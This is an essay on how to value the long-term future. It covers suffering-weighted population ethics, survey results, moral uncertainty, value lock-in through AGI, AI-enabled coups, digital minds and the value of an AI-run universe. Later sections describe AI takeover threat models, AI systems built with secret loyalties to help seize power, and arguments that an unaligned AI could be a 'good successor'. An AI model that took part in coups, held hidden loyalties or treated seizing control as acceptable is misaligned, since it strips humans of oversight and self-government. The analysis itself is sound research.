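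The same reasoning applies to the forecast future, with its 95 happy people and five miserable ones. It can be compared with a middle world in which all 100 people have lives barely worth living. The empty world is not better than the middle world, so if the forecast future is better than the middle world, the empty world can't be better than the forecast future. If lives in the middle world are close enough to zero in value, the forecast future is better than the middle world for any suffering weight below 19. The argument therefore reassures people who accept the asymmetry and give suffering moderate extra weight, but not those who accept it and give suffering a weight of 20.

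Greedy neutrality can also cancel out good things. Suppose we raise the first person in World 1 from a welfare of 5 to 6 and add a second person with a welfare of 1. A world with both people at 5 would be better than this one, since it is more equal and has a higher total. But that world only adds a happy person to World 1, so it is not better than World 1. The world with 6 and 1 therefore isn't better than World 1 either, even though the first person is better off. Adding future people could cancel out other benefits of human survival in the same way. Mogensen concludes that people who accept the asymmetry may struggle to show that survival is good, even if every future life is worth living. They still have a clear reason to prevent the five miserable lives.

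The philosopher David Benatar goes further and argues that being born is always a harm, because the pain in a life counts against it while the pleasure is no advantage over never existing. Mogensen thinks Benatar makes the same mistake about adding bad and neutral things. Benatar accepts that a life of mild pleasure and no pain is no worse than never being born. A life of great happiness and a little pain seems better than that life, so it can't be worse than never being born either.

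### What people say when asked

Philosophers often describe the asymmetry as intuitive. Caviola and colleagues tested this and other intuitions in nine online experiments with 5,776 Americans.

The first study had 474 participants in two groups. One group considered a world of 1,000 inhabitants, some always extremely happy, as if falling in love, and the rest always extremely unhappy, as if under torture. This group's average answer was that about 76% of the inhabitants would have to be happy for the world to be better than nothing, or roughly three happy people for each unhappy one. The other group judged what share of a single life would have to be happy and gave nearly the same average answer, 75%.

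In the second experiment, 356 people saw a scale from −100 to +100, on which 1 was very mild and 100 was the most extreme feeling imaginable. The last column below shows the suffering weight that each average answer implies, if mild means 1 and extreme means 100.

| Happy people | Unhappy people | Share who must be happy | Implied suffering weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extremely happy | Extremely unhappy | 72% | 2.6 |
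| Mildly happy | Mildly unhappy | 65% | 1.8 |
| Mildly happy | Extremely unhappy | 82% | 0.05 |
| Extremely happy | Mildly unhappy | 62% | 160 |

No single weight fits these answers. If suffering and happiness had equal weight, one extremely unhappy person would cancel out 100 mildly happy ones, so 99% would need to be happy, but people asked for only 82%. They seem to have wanted a clear majority to be happy and adjusted that share slightly for intensity. We therefore can't put the three-to-one ratio into a formula for the value of the future.

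The third experiment gives a better estimate. Caviola and colleagues told 278 people that the happiness and suffering were mild and exactly equal in intensity, and that the inhabitants would consider an hour of each neutral overall. On average, participants required 62% happiness for a population and 60% for a life, which implies that they gave suffering about 1.5 times the weight of happiness. But the most common answer was 51%, and 37% of participants answered 50% or 51%, so many people weigh the two equally when the intensities match.

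A future in which 95% of people are happy easily passes all these averages, but it might not pass if people had to decide whether to create it. The Center for Reducing Suffering's *Popular views of population ethics imply a priority on preventing worst-case outcomes* reports a study in which people wanted about 100 happy people for each unhappy one before they would press a button to create a new world. This future has only 19 happy people for each unhappy one. Caviola and colleagues also found in preliminary studies that people asked for more happiness when the question was about pressing a button, but think the wording may explain some of the difference. It is unclear whether preventing extinction is closer to judging a world or to creating one, because it keeps an existing world going but also allows vast numbers of new people to exist.

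People did not share the philosophers' neutrality about creating happy people. In one experiment, 157 participants imagined adding one person to a world of a million people whose lives were neutral. On a scale from 1 (much worse) to 7 (much better), they rated adding an extremely happy person at 5.1 and an extremely unhappy person at 3.1, about equally far from the midpoint of 4. Another experiment, with 369 people, found similarly balanced results when the starting world was empty and when it had ten billion people.

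The balance disappeared when people were asked about large populations. In an experiment with 789 people, participants preferred 10,000 happy people to 1,000, but slightly preferred one billion to ten billion, even though they were told to assume no overcrowding or shortages. When the people were unhappy, participants always preferred the smaller population, and more strongly as the numbers grew. Taken at face value, this favours pessimism about a very large future, because extra happiness soon stops adding value while extra suffering keeps reducing it. Some participants said they still worried about overcrowding, so the result may have little to do with how they value happiness.

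Other answers are hard to defend. Many people thought that a world of 1,000 people in the worst possible agony would be worse than the same world with another 1,000 people in very slightly less agony, apparently because the second world has a better average. But when asked directly whether it is good to add unhappy people who raise the average, they said it was bad. Reinstein, who summarised two expert evaluations of the research for The Unjournal, called it a strong start that needs further work before anyone can be confident about what people in general think. The experiments are decent evidence that ordinary people care about both happiness and suffering, and that few are strictly neutral about happy lives, but they are poor evidence for any particular weighting of suffering against happiness.

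### Being unsure which view is right

Someone who is unsure about these views can treat them like competing forecasts, multiplying the future's value under each view by their confidence in it and adding the results. Suppose Bashir has 60% confidence in equal weights, under which the future's value is 90, and 40% confidence in a suffering weight of 50, under which it is −155. The weighted average is −8, the same value he would get from a suffering weight of 20.6. By this method, he should act as if that weight were correct, even though he thinks equal weights are probably right.

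Mogensen points out that this method tends to make people more pessimistic, because the plausible alternatives to the total view mostly assign the future a lower value. For example, some views hold that a new life makes the world better only if its welfare exceeds a "critical level" above zero, but no plausible view of this kind sets the level below zero. Someone who is equally confident in the total view and in a critical level of 0.4 should act as if the level were 0.2, which lowers the value of the example from 90 to 70. Uncertainty about how to weight suffering has a similar effect, since many people think suffering should count for more than equally intense happiness and hardly anyone thinks it should count for less.

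MacAskill estimates, in a footnote that refers to draft work, that moral uncertainty should lead us to give bad things like suffering about 4 to 10 times the weight of good things like happiness. The example with 95 units of happiness and 5 of suffering is then worth between 45 and 75. A future with 85 units of happiness and 15 of suffering would be worth 25 at a weight of 4 and −65 at a weight of 10. For the future to be better than nothing, happiness must make up more than 80% of the total at the lower weight, or more than about 91% at the higher one. MacAskill expects bad things to be less common than missed opportunities for good ones, and thinks s-risks are hard to reduce. He therefore suspects that making good futures better is usually a higher priority than reducing s-risks, but is "far from certain".

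All such estimates depend on how we put the views on one scale. Bashir's average assumed that happiness has the same value under both views and that suffering is 50 times worse under one of them. He could instead assume that suffering is equally bad under both and that happiness is only a fiftieth as valuable under that one. Under that view, the future's value is then about −3 instead of −155, and the average rises from −8 to about 53. His confidence in each view hasn't changed, but the suffering weight he should act on has fallen from 20.6 to about 1.6. Neither assumption is obviously right.

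Lexical views make this worse. If Bashir gives even 1% confidence to a view on which one life of agony is infinitely bad, that view decides everything. The same happens if he instead gives it to a view on which the best lives are infinitely more valuable than everything else. The asymmetry may not give a number at all, since on Mogensen's reading the future is neither better nor worse than nothing, nor equally good.

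MacAskill and colleagues have proposed rescaling views that have no common unit so that each view's influence depends only on how confident we are in it. Mogensen notes that after this rescaling, no view can have more at stake than another when there are only two options. In a choice between survival and extinction, Bashir's 60% confidence in equal weights would therefore favour survival, whether the other view gave suffering a weight of 50 or 50,000. Rescaling prevents extreme views from dominating the decision, but it ignores how much worse one view considers the outcome, which is what people who give suffering a very high weight most want others to take into account.

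## Whether values will improve or be fixed in place

Bashir is unsure how much weight suffering deserves. He might leave the question to later generations, who will have far longer to think about it. This plan works only if values tend to improve with time and nobody fixes them in place too early.

### The record so far

The abolition of slavery is the best evidence for optimism about values. In the fourth century, the bishop Gregory of Nyssa became one of the first people on record to condemn slavery outright, and for well over a thousand years hardly anyone with power agreed. In 1860 the United States alone held nearly four million people in slavery. In 1981 Mauritania became the last country to abolish it in law, though forced labour continues illegally. Everyday violence has declined too. Historians estimate that medieval England had about 20 murders a year for every 100,000 people, compared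 with about one today.

Farm animals have fared much worse. Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise*, by Moorhouse and MacAskill, points out that factory farming did not exist in 1900. People now kill about 200 million chickens a day. Someone who gives a chicken's suffering even a small fraction of the weight of a person's could conclude that the world as a whole got worse during a century in which it got better for people.

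People with other moral views see other losses. A total utilitarian might regret that families have become smaller. If American women had kept having at least four children each, the United States would now have over a billion people, most of them living in comfort. Many countries also now regulate new medicines more strictly, and the rise of mass imprisonment has caused much suffering.

People also judge the past by values they inherited from it, so history will seem to them like moral progress whichever values it produced. The World Values Survey finds that as countries grow richer, their people become more secular and care more about self-expression. This shows many societies moving in the same direction, but a traditionalist could see the same change as decline.

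### Arguments or incentives

Whether values will keep improving depends on why they changed in the past. If people gave up slavery because they heard better arguments, then better arguments should continue to improve values, and AI could supply many of them. If they gave it up because freedom was more profitable, moral progress will last only as long as it is profitable.

Moorhouse and MacAskill describe several explanations for the spread of liberal values that give no reason to expect further progress. These values may have spread through luck, and might not have spread if Germany had won the Second World War or the Soviet Union had won the Cold War. Liberal societies may do better economically while they depend on educated workers, an advantage that could disappear once human labour has no economic value. Countries may also conform to each other's values to avoid war and make trade easier.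 In 1890, under heavy pressure from the American government, the president of the Mormon Church announced a revelation against polygamy, and most Mormons now disapprove of it. Britain similarly pressed many other countries to give up the slave trade.

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) takes the economic explanation furthest. It argues that economies, states and cultures have served human interests only because they needed people to take part. For example, a government that relies on income tax has to keep its workers productive and reasonably content, but would no longer have to if its revenue came from AI companies instead. Companies and governments that kept humans involved would lose ground to those that didn't, so institutions could stop serving human interests without any AI system plotting against people.

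Britain's own decision to end slavery is harder to explain by self-interest. In 1833 Parliament agreed to pay slaveholders £20 million, about 40% of the government's yearly spending, to free most of the empire's slaves. Paying the slaveholders was far from perfectly just, but the decision shows that moral conviction can outweigh financial interests.

However, conviction was only part of the cause, because enslaved people, women and workers also resisted and campaigned for themselves. Chickens can't do this, and neither can people who never come to exist. Engineers could also design digital minds that never complain about their work. Past progress is therefore decent evidence that argument can end a cruelty, but much weaker evidence that it will end cruelties whose victims don't protest.

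### Agreement after long reflection

Perhaps people will do better once they have wise AI advisers and plenty of time. Moorhouse and MacAskill consider whether, under good conditions, most people with power would come to hold the correct moral view and act on it. Kindness isn't enough for this, because a kind person may not be aiming at whatever is best. Suppose Alice gives to the poor because she cares about them, and would carry on even if she learned that something else did more good. A society of people like her could miss a narrow target.

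People's current agreement about values may not lead to convergence, because much of what they agree on, such as health and wealth, is useful for almost any purpose. Someone who thinks only pleasure matters and someone who thinks people should get what they want will both support hospitals. With far more advanced technology, the first might turn people into beings in constant, undifferentiated bliss, with hardly any wants left to satisfy. Moorhouse and MacAskill compare the two to walkers who leave the same spot in different directions and are still close together after ten metres, but may be far apart after a hundred miles.

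AI could run billions of simulated reflections for each person, each lasting the equivalent of millions of years, but people might still ignore the results. Politicians tend to pick advisers who share their outlook and ask them how to act on it, not whether it is wrong. Someone might suspect that after endless reflection they would see no reason to favour their partner over a stranger, and still buy their partner a birthday present. Even a willing listener may be unable to follow the argument in the time available, as a Sumerian priest would struggle to follow the case for online privacy.

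In 2018 MacAskill suggested that humanity might need 10,000 years to work out its values. Torges (2026), in *How long is the long reflection?*, has the impression that people in the field now take seriously the idea that AI could cut this to weeks or months. Torges thinks AI can greatly speed up learning, but that changes in what people care about will still happen at a human pace. If so, the technology for fixing values in place could arrive long before people have finished forming them.

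Moorhouse and MacAskill also argue that people may not come to share the same values even if they aren't stubborn. If there are objective moral facts, the correct view will probably strike most people as strange or even alien, so they may learn it without caring, or avoid learning it in case they start to care. If there are no such facts, nothing would make people with different starting points converge. Even two utilitarians would have to agree on what pleasure is, which experiences are best and which physical structures produce them most efficiently.

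Greater wealth may not make people much more altruistic, even though in theory those who have everything they want for themselves should spend the rest on others. The world's billionaires own about $16 trillion and give away about $50 billion a year, or 6% of the $800 billion they would earn annually at a 5% return. Future technology will also give people new self-interested ways to spend without limit, such as making thousands of blissful copies of themselves or collecting galaxies.

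These arguments made MacAskill more hopeful because they allow for compromise. He used to think a future in which humanity survives would have less than 1% of the value of the best feasible one. He later raised that estimate to around 10%, and has settled on 5% to 10%. The doubts about convergence are convincing if most of the value depends on fine details. But on an easygoing moral view, people need only agree that everyone should thrive and nobody should be miserable, and reflection seems much more likely to produce that agreement.

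### Trading with people who disagree

Even if only a few people end up with the right values, those few might get much of what they want by trading. Moorhouse and MacAskill imagine a millionaire who wants every Roman coin that shows Julius Caesar. Other collectors care less about these coins, so the millionaire could buy most of them with a tiny share of the world's wealth.

Moral views can fit together in the same way. Suppose most people want a common-sense utopia and a minority are total utilitarians. If the majority got the Milky Way and the minority got every other reachable galaxy, both groups would get nearly everything they hoped for. Groups with different values can also use the same resources to satisfy both, for example by creating a society whose members are both very happy and very wise. And if most people care only slightly how they treat digital minds, those who care a lot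 could pay them to be kinder. AI could make such deals easier to find and enforce.

Trade works much less well between people who all want as much as possible of different things. Suppose 1,000 people own equal shares of the reachable universe. Nine hundred of them can satisfy all their wants close to home, so they sell their distant galaxies cheaply to the other hundred, whose wants are unlimited. Only one of those hundred wants what is actually best. That person's share rises from 0.1% to about 1%, but the other 99% still goes to other purposes. These numbers are based on Moorhouse and MacAskill's rough guess that altruists will be about ten times as common among people with unlimited wants as in the whole population.

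The timing of bargains over future resources also matters. People who are not yet rich might happily accept a comfortable life in return for their claim to distant galaxies. Once they have every comfort, they can only use more resources for wants that never run out, so they will demand more for that claim. Waiting for people to become wiser could therefore make it harder to reach a deal. The rules for collective decisions matter as well, because a majority vote could ban something that a minority values enormously and would have traded resources to get.

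### What threats could undo

The same differences that make trade possible also make extortion possible, which worries people who prioritize reducing suffering. Even if nobody carries out a threat, compassionate people could end up handing over most of their resources, since they may be less willing to make threats of their own.

Threats that people do carry out could reduce the future's value far more. Suppose trade would bring the future to 60 on the scale where the best feasible future is 100, and 1% of resources then go to carrying out threats. If this causes one unit of suffering and the suffering weight is one, the future is still worth 59. With a weight of ten it is worth 50, and with a weight of 60 it is worth zero.

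Moorhouse and MacAskill work out what trade would achieve under different moral views. A "mostly-great" future is more than half as valuable as the best feasible one.

| Moral view | Mostly-great future if people carry out some threats? | If nobody does? |
|---|---|---|
| Value has a ceiling, and good and bad offset each other first | Likely | Likely |
| The same, but bad things count much more | Unlikely | Likely |
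| Value has a ceiling, and good and bad count separately | Unlikely, and perhaps no better than extinction | Likely |
| Value has no ceiling | Only if other people's aims happen to fit | Only if other people's aims happen to fit |
| The same, but bad things count much more | Unlikely | Only if other people's aims happen to fit |

Preventing threats makes a large difference to three of the five rows, so it could be worth large sacrifices. But it isn't clear that every group would agree to a legal system that banned threats. There is little public research on the problem, partly because people worry that writing about threats will encourage them. Moorhouse and MacAskill say they have not studied it closely, and nobody has measured how large the danger is, although their hopes for trade depend on it.

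### How values could become permanent

All of this assumes that people stay free to argue, bargain and change their minds. Forethought's *AGI and Lock-in* (Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman, 2023) describes how that freedom could end. It assumes the existence of artificial general intelligence (AGI), defined as AI that can do any task at least as well and as cheaply as a human. It defines a feature of the future as locked in when its long-run outcome goes from notably uncertain to much less uncertain. On this definition, the world would be locked in even if its rulers could still change course, as long as they almost certainly never would.

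Values last only if somebody records them accurately. A written constitution leaves gaps, and nobody can ask the people who wrote the Bible what they would have thought about a new technology. An AI system that had studied a set of values in detail could answer such questions, and its owners could copy it exactly.

Keeping several copies of data protects it against damage. If each copy has a one in a thousand chance of an error before the next check, the chance of losing the right answer in a majority vote is about three in a million with three copies and one in 100 million with five. These figures assume that errors are independent, so the owners would need to keep the copies far enough apart that one earthquake or meteor could not destroy them all.

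The values also need something to enforce them. In Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence*, MacAskill imagines a dominant country or alliance that trains an AI to uphold a constitution and makes every military and police AI obey it. As these systems learn and change, the government can reload the original AI to check whether they still follow the constitution. MacAskill compares this to asking the ghosts of Madison and Hamilton, rather than the Supreme Court, what the US Constitution means. Two rival countries could enforce a treaty the same way.

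Death has always limited how long one person can impose their values. MacAskill asks us to imagine that Stalin could have filled the government, the police and the army with copies of his own mind. Biological people might also stop ageing. Even if leaders still died, they could design successors who agreed with them, and they would not need secret police if they designed the population to love them. Democracies could make a milder version of this mistake by choosing their children's values, which could stop moral progress if it depends on children disagreeing with their parents. Some people might also alter their own minds so that they could never doubt their religion or party.

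Early claims in space could have the same effect on power. If star systems are much easier to defend than to attack, whoever gets them first can keep them for as long as they like. A rule of "finders keepers" would favour the strongest groups at the time, and an auction would favour the richest. Groups could make these claims soon after AI speeds up technology, because sending small probes to every star system in the Milky Way and every galaxy in reach would probably take just minutes or hours of the Sun's total energy output. In a November 2026 podcast, Forethought's Tom Davidson and the researcher Avi Parrack discuss whether the United States could use its launch capacity to shut rivals out of space much sooner than that. They think SpaceX could give the country about 99% of the world's launch capacity once the company's Starship rocket is flying.

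Leaders don't need all these tools at the start. MacAskill describes leaders who secure their power for ten years, use that time to secure another 20, then another 40, and so on. At that rate, they cover a million years in 17 steps. If each step succeeds 99% of the time, they have about an 84% chance of getting that far. If each succeeds 90% of the time, the chance is about 17%. The argument therefore requires that leaders become extremely reliable at keeping power, but not that they start out immortal or all-powerful.

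### What brought earlier regimes down

The obvious objection to lock-in is that no regime has ever held power permanently. Nazi Germany lasted 12 years, though Hitler had promised a thousand. The Aztec empire lasted about a century before the Spanish and their local allies destroyed it. *AGI and Lock-in* examines the main reasons regimes have fallen and whether AI would remove them.

A government or alliance that ruled the world would have no foreign enemies to worry about, except any aliens it met. Rebellion would also be much harder, because many governments fall when soldiers or police change sides or refuse to shoot, and AI forces loyal to the regime would do neither. Ordinary citizens without powerful AI of their own would have little chance of overthrowing it.

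The evidence is mixed on how much the deaths of leaders keep values from being fixed in place. The economist Bryan Caplan argues that changes of leader caused most of the ideological change in the communist Soviet Union and China. But an analysis by Anders Sandberg suggests that without ageing, the average dictator would stay in power only four years longer. Most dictators lose power in other ways, so longer lives alone would probably not be enough to keep their values in place. Longer lives would matter much more if AI also stopped coups.

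Competition is a more serious difficulty. Carlsmith (2025), in *Video and transcript of talk on "Can goodness compete?"*, considers whether good values are at a disadvantage against "locust-like" ones. A civilisation that stops to care for its members might lose to one that puts everything into spreading. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman expect values to matter less in such contests if AI systems can pursue any goal equally well, because a kind owner's AI could then compete as hard as a cruel owner's. An already dominant coalition could also stop rivals before they became a threat. Without such a coalition or strong defences, competition could prevent anyone from locking in their values, but it might also produce a future that nobody chose.

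Value drift is the hardest objection to rule out. Human values seem to be spread across countless habits and intuitions, and if AI systems' values are too, learning new facts could slowly change them. To prevent this, an institution could keep restarting its AI systems from a tested copy, ask many copies with different experiences to vote, or even ban the kinds of philosophy that might change their minds. But an institution that stopped new thinking might also fail to invent what it needed to survive, such as a way to leave Earth before the Sun makes it uninhabitable. And if careful moral thought leads everyone to similar conclusions, only institutions that refused to do it could keep different values.

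Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman admit that they can't rule out every source of drift. Leaving aliens aside, they think it more likely than not that a society could stay stable for a trillion years. They are more confident about a million years on Earth, which even a completely stagnant society could achieve. They argue only that such stability is possible, and they assume that somebody solves alignment first. If nobody does, they expect AI systems to end up in control rather than human history to continue as before.

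One argument that lock-in is likely is that even a small yearly chance of it adds up over time. Suppose that each year there is a one in a thousand chance of entering a state that is very hard to leave. The chance of having entered one is 63% after 1,000 years and over 99% after 5,000. If such states exist and nothing drives the yearly chance towards zero, the main uncertainty is which one humanity reaches and how soon. MacAskill expects events this century to remove about a third of the variance in the value of the future, with most of that reduction coming from causes other than extinction or AI takeover.

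### Who could take control

Power is still fairly widely spread. According to 80,000 Hours' *Extreme power concentration*, no country earns more than a quarter of the world's income and no company earns as much as 1%, though almost six billion people live in countries without free and fair elections. Cotra (2026), in *Could a company overpower nations?*, notes that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have been within a few months of each other in capability. This closeness protects everyone else, but Cotra worries that it might not last if AI begins to speed up AI research.

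In *AI-Enabled Coups*, Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025) identify three ways AI could help a small group seize a country. Leaders could replace officials and soldiers with AI systems loyal only to them. Someone could build secret loyalties into systems that other people then trust. Or a few people could have sole access to AI that is good at planning a coup. Davidson and colleagues recommend setting clear rules on the legitimate use of AI, enforcing them with technical measures, and making sure that several organisations have the means to prevent a coup.

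In *Paths to extreme power concentration*, Stefan Torges, posting as nonplus (2026), estimates a 23% chance that fewer than 25 people will end up controlling the future, assuming that superintelligence arrives this century and reliably does what its controllers intend. More than half of the risk involves presidents, prime ministers or dictators. In the two likeliest scenarios, an autocracy gets ahead of democratic countries in AI, or an elected leader joins forces with a leading AI company. Company leaders acting alone account for only about 8%, mainly because their own government could see the danger and stop them. These are partly gut estimates with wide ranges, but they put the risk far too high to ignore.

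Concentrating power in a group that small would also remove most of the hope for moral trade. Suppose one person in a thousand holds the correct moral view. The chance that at least one member holds it is about 2.5% in a random group of 25, but almost 100% in a random group of 10,000. People who seize power are not a random sample, and are probably worse than average.

Someone who expects values never to converge might decide to seek power personally, believing that nobody else would use it well. Moorhouse and MacAskill reply with a calculation. A person who starts with a billionth of the world's power and multiplies it by a hundred might gain about a millionth of the value of having it all. If careful thinkers do tend to agree, and surviving futures are worth 10% of the best, someone could gain as much by raising humanity's chance of survival by one in 100,000. That is a lot for one career,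 so the calculation alone is a weak argument against seeking power, and ordinary moral rules against grabbing it are a better one.

### The values given to AI systems

Solving alignment could make coups easier, because an AI that always obeys will also obey a tyrant. MacAskill therefore wants advanced AI to accept correction from humans and also to have "good, reflective values." An AI soldier that refused to attack a parliament would help prevent a coup, as reluctant human soldiers have in the past.

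This gives the people who write an AI's values a lot of influence. If millions of copies advise citizens, run offices and help to train their successors, one company's choices could spread further than any constitution has. A reflective AI is less likely to preserve its makers' mistakes, but its openness to change makes it harder to predict, because its values could drift rather than improve. Work on the problem is recent. In October 2026, Forethought published Davidson's *Hard cases for AI behavioural design* and an article on whether a first mover could lock everyone else out of space.

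### What the belief about progress decides

Suppose Bashir thinks that permanently fixing today's values would produce a future worth 10, and that a small ruling group would fix values that produce a future worth 2. How much good it would do to prevent either outcome depends on what would happen to values if nobody fixed them.

| If nobody fixes values | Value of the future | Gain from cutting the chance of locking in today's values by one percentage point | The same for the ruling group's values |
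|---|---|---|---|
| They improve | 30 | +0.20 | +0.28 |
| They decay | 4 | −0.06 | +0.02 |
| Nothing anyone fixes can last | The same either way | 0 | 0 |

If values improve by default, locking in even today's decent ones loses two thirds of the future's potential value. If values decay by default, locking in today's makes the future better, so preventing lock-in does harm. Preventing the ruling group's takeover is worthwhile in both cases, so Bashir can support work against coups without deciding whether moral progress will continue.

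He needs a view on progress before he opposes all lock-in. If he is sure that values can last, he should want to keep today's values open to change as long as the chance of improvement is above 23%. That threshold rises to about 85% if decay would lead to a future full of suffering, worth −100. Carla has more reason than Anna to lock in a few protections early, such as a ban on torturing digital minds.

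Whether we should expect values to improve depends partly on what caused past moral progress. Someone who credits moral argument should expect more progress if values remain open to change. Someone who agrees with Kulveit and colleagues that institutions have treated people well because they depended on them should expect values to get worse once AI does the work, and should want to secure rights and democratic control while people still have bargaining power. The historical evidence is too mixed to justify great confidence in either forecast.

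Supporters of the "wash out" objection, in the last row of the table, say that extinction lasts forever while every other effect of our actions fades, so altruists should concentrate on survival. The mechanisms of lock-in are a good answer to the claim that nothing else can last, but a weaker one to sceptics who accept that something will last and doubt that anyone today can tell which efforts will make it better. MacAskill replies that people already make such judgements when they assume a future run by AI would be worse than one run by humans.

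*AGI and Lock-in* suggests an option between fixing values and leaving them open: making institutions stable against everything except changes that people endorse, such as those that come from voting or moral reflection. Some stability may be necessary, because a completely open society could not stop a group from ending that openness. The founders of such institutions would still have to decide who gets a vote and what counts as reflection, and they could get that wrong.

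Another possibility is to make early commitments explicitly temporary, so that wiser people with better AI can revisit them. MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025), in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, consider which problems humanity can leave to superintelligence and which it would arrive too late to solve. Temporary rules for space or for AI governments would delay permanent decisions, but whoever holds power when the rules expire will have a strong reason to renew them, and each renewal makes them more likely to become permanent.

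## What digital minds and an AI takeover would add or subtract

Temporary rules for space or for AI governments would also affect how people create and treat digital minds. Digital minds could eventually experience most of the happiness and suffering in the universe, so the value of the future may depend more on their lives than on human lives. After an AI takeover, they might be the only minds left in this part of space.

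### Why digital minds could dominate the total

Raising a person takes about twenty years, and nobody can copy a brain or speed it up. *Altruists Should Prioritize Artificial Intelligence* (Gloor, 2016) describes how software does not have these limits. Signals travel millions of times faster in computer hardware than in a brain, and a computer can be as big as a warehouse. If engineers learned to emulate a human brain, they could make a hundred copies of a brilliant scientist and run them fast enough to do years of research in days. They could also reset the copies to a well-rested state instead of letting them sleep.

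If a company ran a million copies of one emulated person at a thousand times human speed, the copies would together live through a billion years of experience each year, about an eighth as much as everyone alive today. By Bostrom's figures, filling the Virgo Supercluster with digital minds instead of biological humans would multiply the number of lives by about 10^15.

Builders could also choose what digital minds want and how they feel. Animals evolved to feel pain because it helped them survive, but an engineer might leave pain out or make it far worse without noticing. The average digital life could therefore be much better or much worse than a human one. If computers can't have experiences, a universe containing only machines would be worth no more than an empty one to anyone who values only welfare.

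### What specialists expect

For *Futures with Digital Minds*, Lucius Caviola and Bradford Saad surveyed 67 digital minds researchers, AI and policy experts, professional forecasters, and academics such as philosophers and cognitive scientists in February and March 2025. The median respondent gave a 90% chance that digital minds are possible in principle. Respondents put the chance that anyone will ever create one at 73%, with median estimates of 20% by 2030 and 50% by 2050. Respondents considered only minds that could feel at least roughly as much as a typical human, so these estimates don't count simpler systems.

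Caviola and Saad then asked respondents to assume that the first digital mind will be a machine-learning system created no later than 2040. On that assumption, the median respondent expected the collective welfare capacity of digital minds to equal that of a billion humans within five years of the first one's creation. Welfare capacity is how much well-being or suffering a mind can experience, so this forecast leaves open whether digital minds would be happy.

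Of the 67 respondents, 52 also predicted the overall welfare of all digital minds in existence ten years after the first, on a scale from 1 (strongly negative) to 7 (strongly positive), with 4 as roughly neutral. The median was 5, the mean was 4.4 and the standard deviation was 1.5. About 20% expected a negative total. Because the median was 5, at least half expected a positive one, so no more than about 30% chose neutral. The lower mean suggests that the pessimists tended to give more extreme answers than the optimists.

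The optimists thought engineers might design digital minds to be happy. Training could link success at a task with pleasant experiences, so digital minds would enjoy their work by default. Happy ones might also be more productive and easier to sell. Digital minds might also be able to edit out whatever made them suffer.

The pessimists expected companies to design digital minds to be useful and obedient, with little thought for their welfare. Owners who don't believe their software can feel may treat it as a tool or a toy. Digital minds might have no legal protection, little control over their lives and endless dull work. Some respondents worried most about training, where strong reward and punishment signals could cause intense suffering before release. The median respondent expected only 10% of digital minds' welfare to occur in that period, but the mean was 23%.

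The argument that happiness is good for business is weak, since factory farms make money from miserable animals. Designers could do more to make digital minds happy, but only if they know they are making minds. If a mind arises as a by-product of other work, nobody will have tried to make it happy. The median respondent expected people to create just 37% of digital minds on purpose, though answers clustered at almost none, around half and almost all.

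A slight lean towards positive welfare can also easily reverse if suffering counts for more than happiness. Suppose digital minds have 55 units of happiness for every 45 of suffering. The total is +10 if the two count equally, but −12.5 if suffering counts 1.5 times as much. Ordinary people's answers implied about that weight when Caviola and colleagues matched the intensities of happiness and suffering.

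Caviola and Saad acknowledge that they probably over-recruited people who find digital minds likely or important. This could have raised the 73%, but a larger and more representative survey of AI researchers also gave 2050 as the median date for a 50% chance. The bias's effect on the answers about welfare is harder to judge, because either fear of digital suffering or hope for digital bliss could draw someone to the subject.

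The welfare question also covers only the first ten years. Many of the pessimists' reasons apply to a period when people don't yet understand the digital minds they have made. Later generations could correct this, unless someone had already locked in the early rules.

### How much an AI-run universe would be worth

Many people who worry about AI assume that a takeover would destroy nearly all of the future's value. AI Impacts' *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case* sets out the reasoning before criticising it. The argument is that nobody knows how to give an AI human goals, and that almost any other goal gives it a reason to seize control of everything. On this view, value is also fragile, so even an AI with goals similar to ours would create a future about as bad, by human standards, as an empty universe.

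If a small error in an AI's values removes nearly all the value of the future, a small error in the values of whoever governs humanity should do the same. Someone who accepts *No Easy Eutopia* should therefore rate both human-governed and AI-governed futures low, and the gap between them may be smaller than it first seems.

Matthew Barnett argues in *Analyzing the moral value of unaligned AIs* that the low estimates often come from a stereotype. People imagine a paperclip maximizer, or assume that an AI will have alien or random preferences unless people make an extraordinary effort to prevent it. A real AI might have more complicated aims and might be conscious. Anyone who agrees with Greaves that the end of *Homo sapiens* isn't bad in itself needs another reason to prefer human control, such as a belief that the AI systems would feel nothing, suffer, or create less happiness than people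 would.

Christiano gives one such reason by distinguishing whether an AI's own experiences matter morally from whether we should be glad if it gets what it wants. People who sympathize with AI tend to merge these questions. He thinks the second matters far more for the long run, because an AI that controls galaxies will fill them with whatever it is trying to produce. The amount of valuable experience that arises by accident will probably be tiny compared with what someone could create on purpose.

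Optimists tend to compare AI systems to children, who will make their own strange art. Christiano thinks it is just as accurate to compare them to corporations, and imagines an automated PepsiCo that spreads through space in pursuit of something like profit. He also warns that companies will be able to make AI systems that are very good at seeming lovable, so that people who doubt such a system should inherit the universe might look like monsters.

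But Christiano doesn't think every unaligned AI would waste the universe. In one thought experiment, we simulate the evolution of life on another Earth until a civilisation appears, and then give it control of our world. If every civilisation did this, they would in effect swap homes, which seems better than each running a 10% risk of extinction. Christiano calls the plan implausible, and selfish civilisations would undermine it by accepting a new home without giving up their own. He uses the thought experiment to argue that at least some unaligned minds would make good successors.

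Christiano calls an AI a good successor if he would rather put it in charge than accept a 90% chance of aligned AI and a 10% chance of extinction. If extinction is worth 0, such an AI would have to achieve at least 90% of the value that an aligned one would. Most unaligned systems probably wouldn't qualify. When he forced himself to guess, Christiano estimated that an unaligned AI's own flourishing would recover 25% of the value lost by failing to align it. He thought further research could change this estimate to zero or to more than 90%. Even if an unaligned AI would probably be a good successor, he would rather build aligned AI first, because people could still decide to hand over control later.

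Christiano's 25% is a guess, but the range around it shows that a person can take AI takeover very seriously without treating an AI-run future as worthless.

### More suffering or less

People who put preventing suffering first ask the narrower question of whether an AI takeover would increase or reduce suffering. In the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Artificial Intelligence and Its Implications for Future Suffering*, Tomasik compares the suffering from a typical AI that has escaped human control with the suffering from one that follows human values. The figures, which Tomasik calls made up, are in arbitrary units.

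| Source | AI out of control | AI with human values |
|---|---|---|
| Programs that do the AI's work | −20 | −30 |
| Experiments and scientific simulations | −80 | −60 |
| Projects that humans would find extreme | −10 | – |
| Simulations that people value for their own sake | – | −100 |
| Sadists with access to computers | – | −15 |
| Preserving or simulating wild nature | – | −3.2 |
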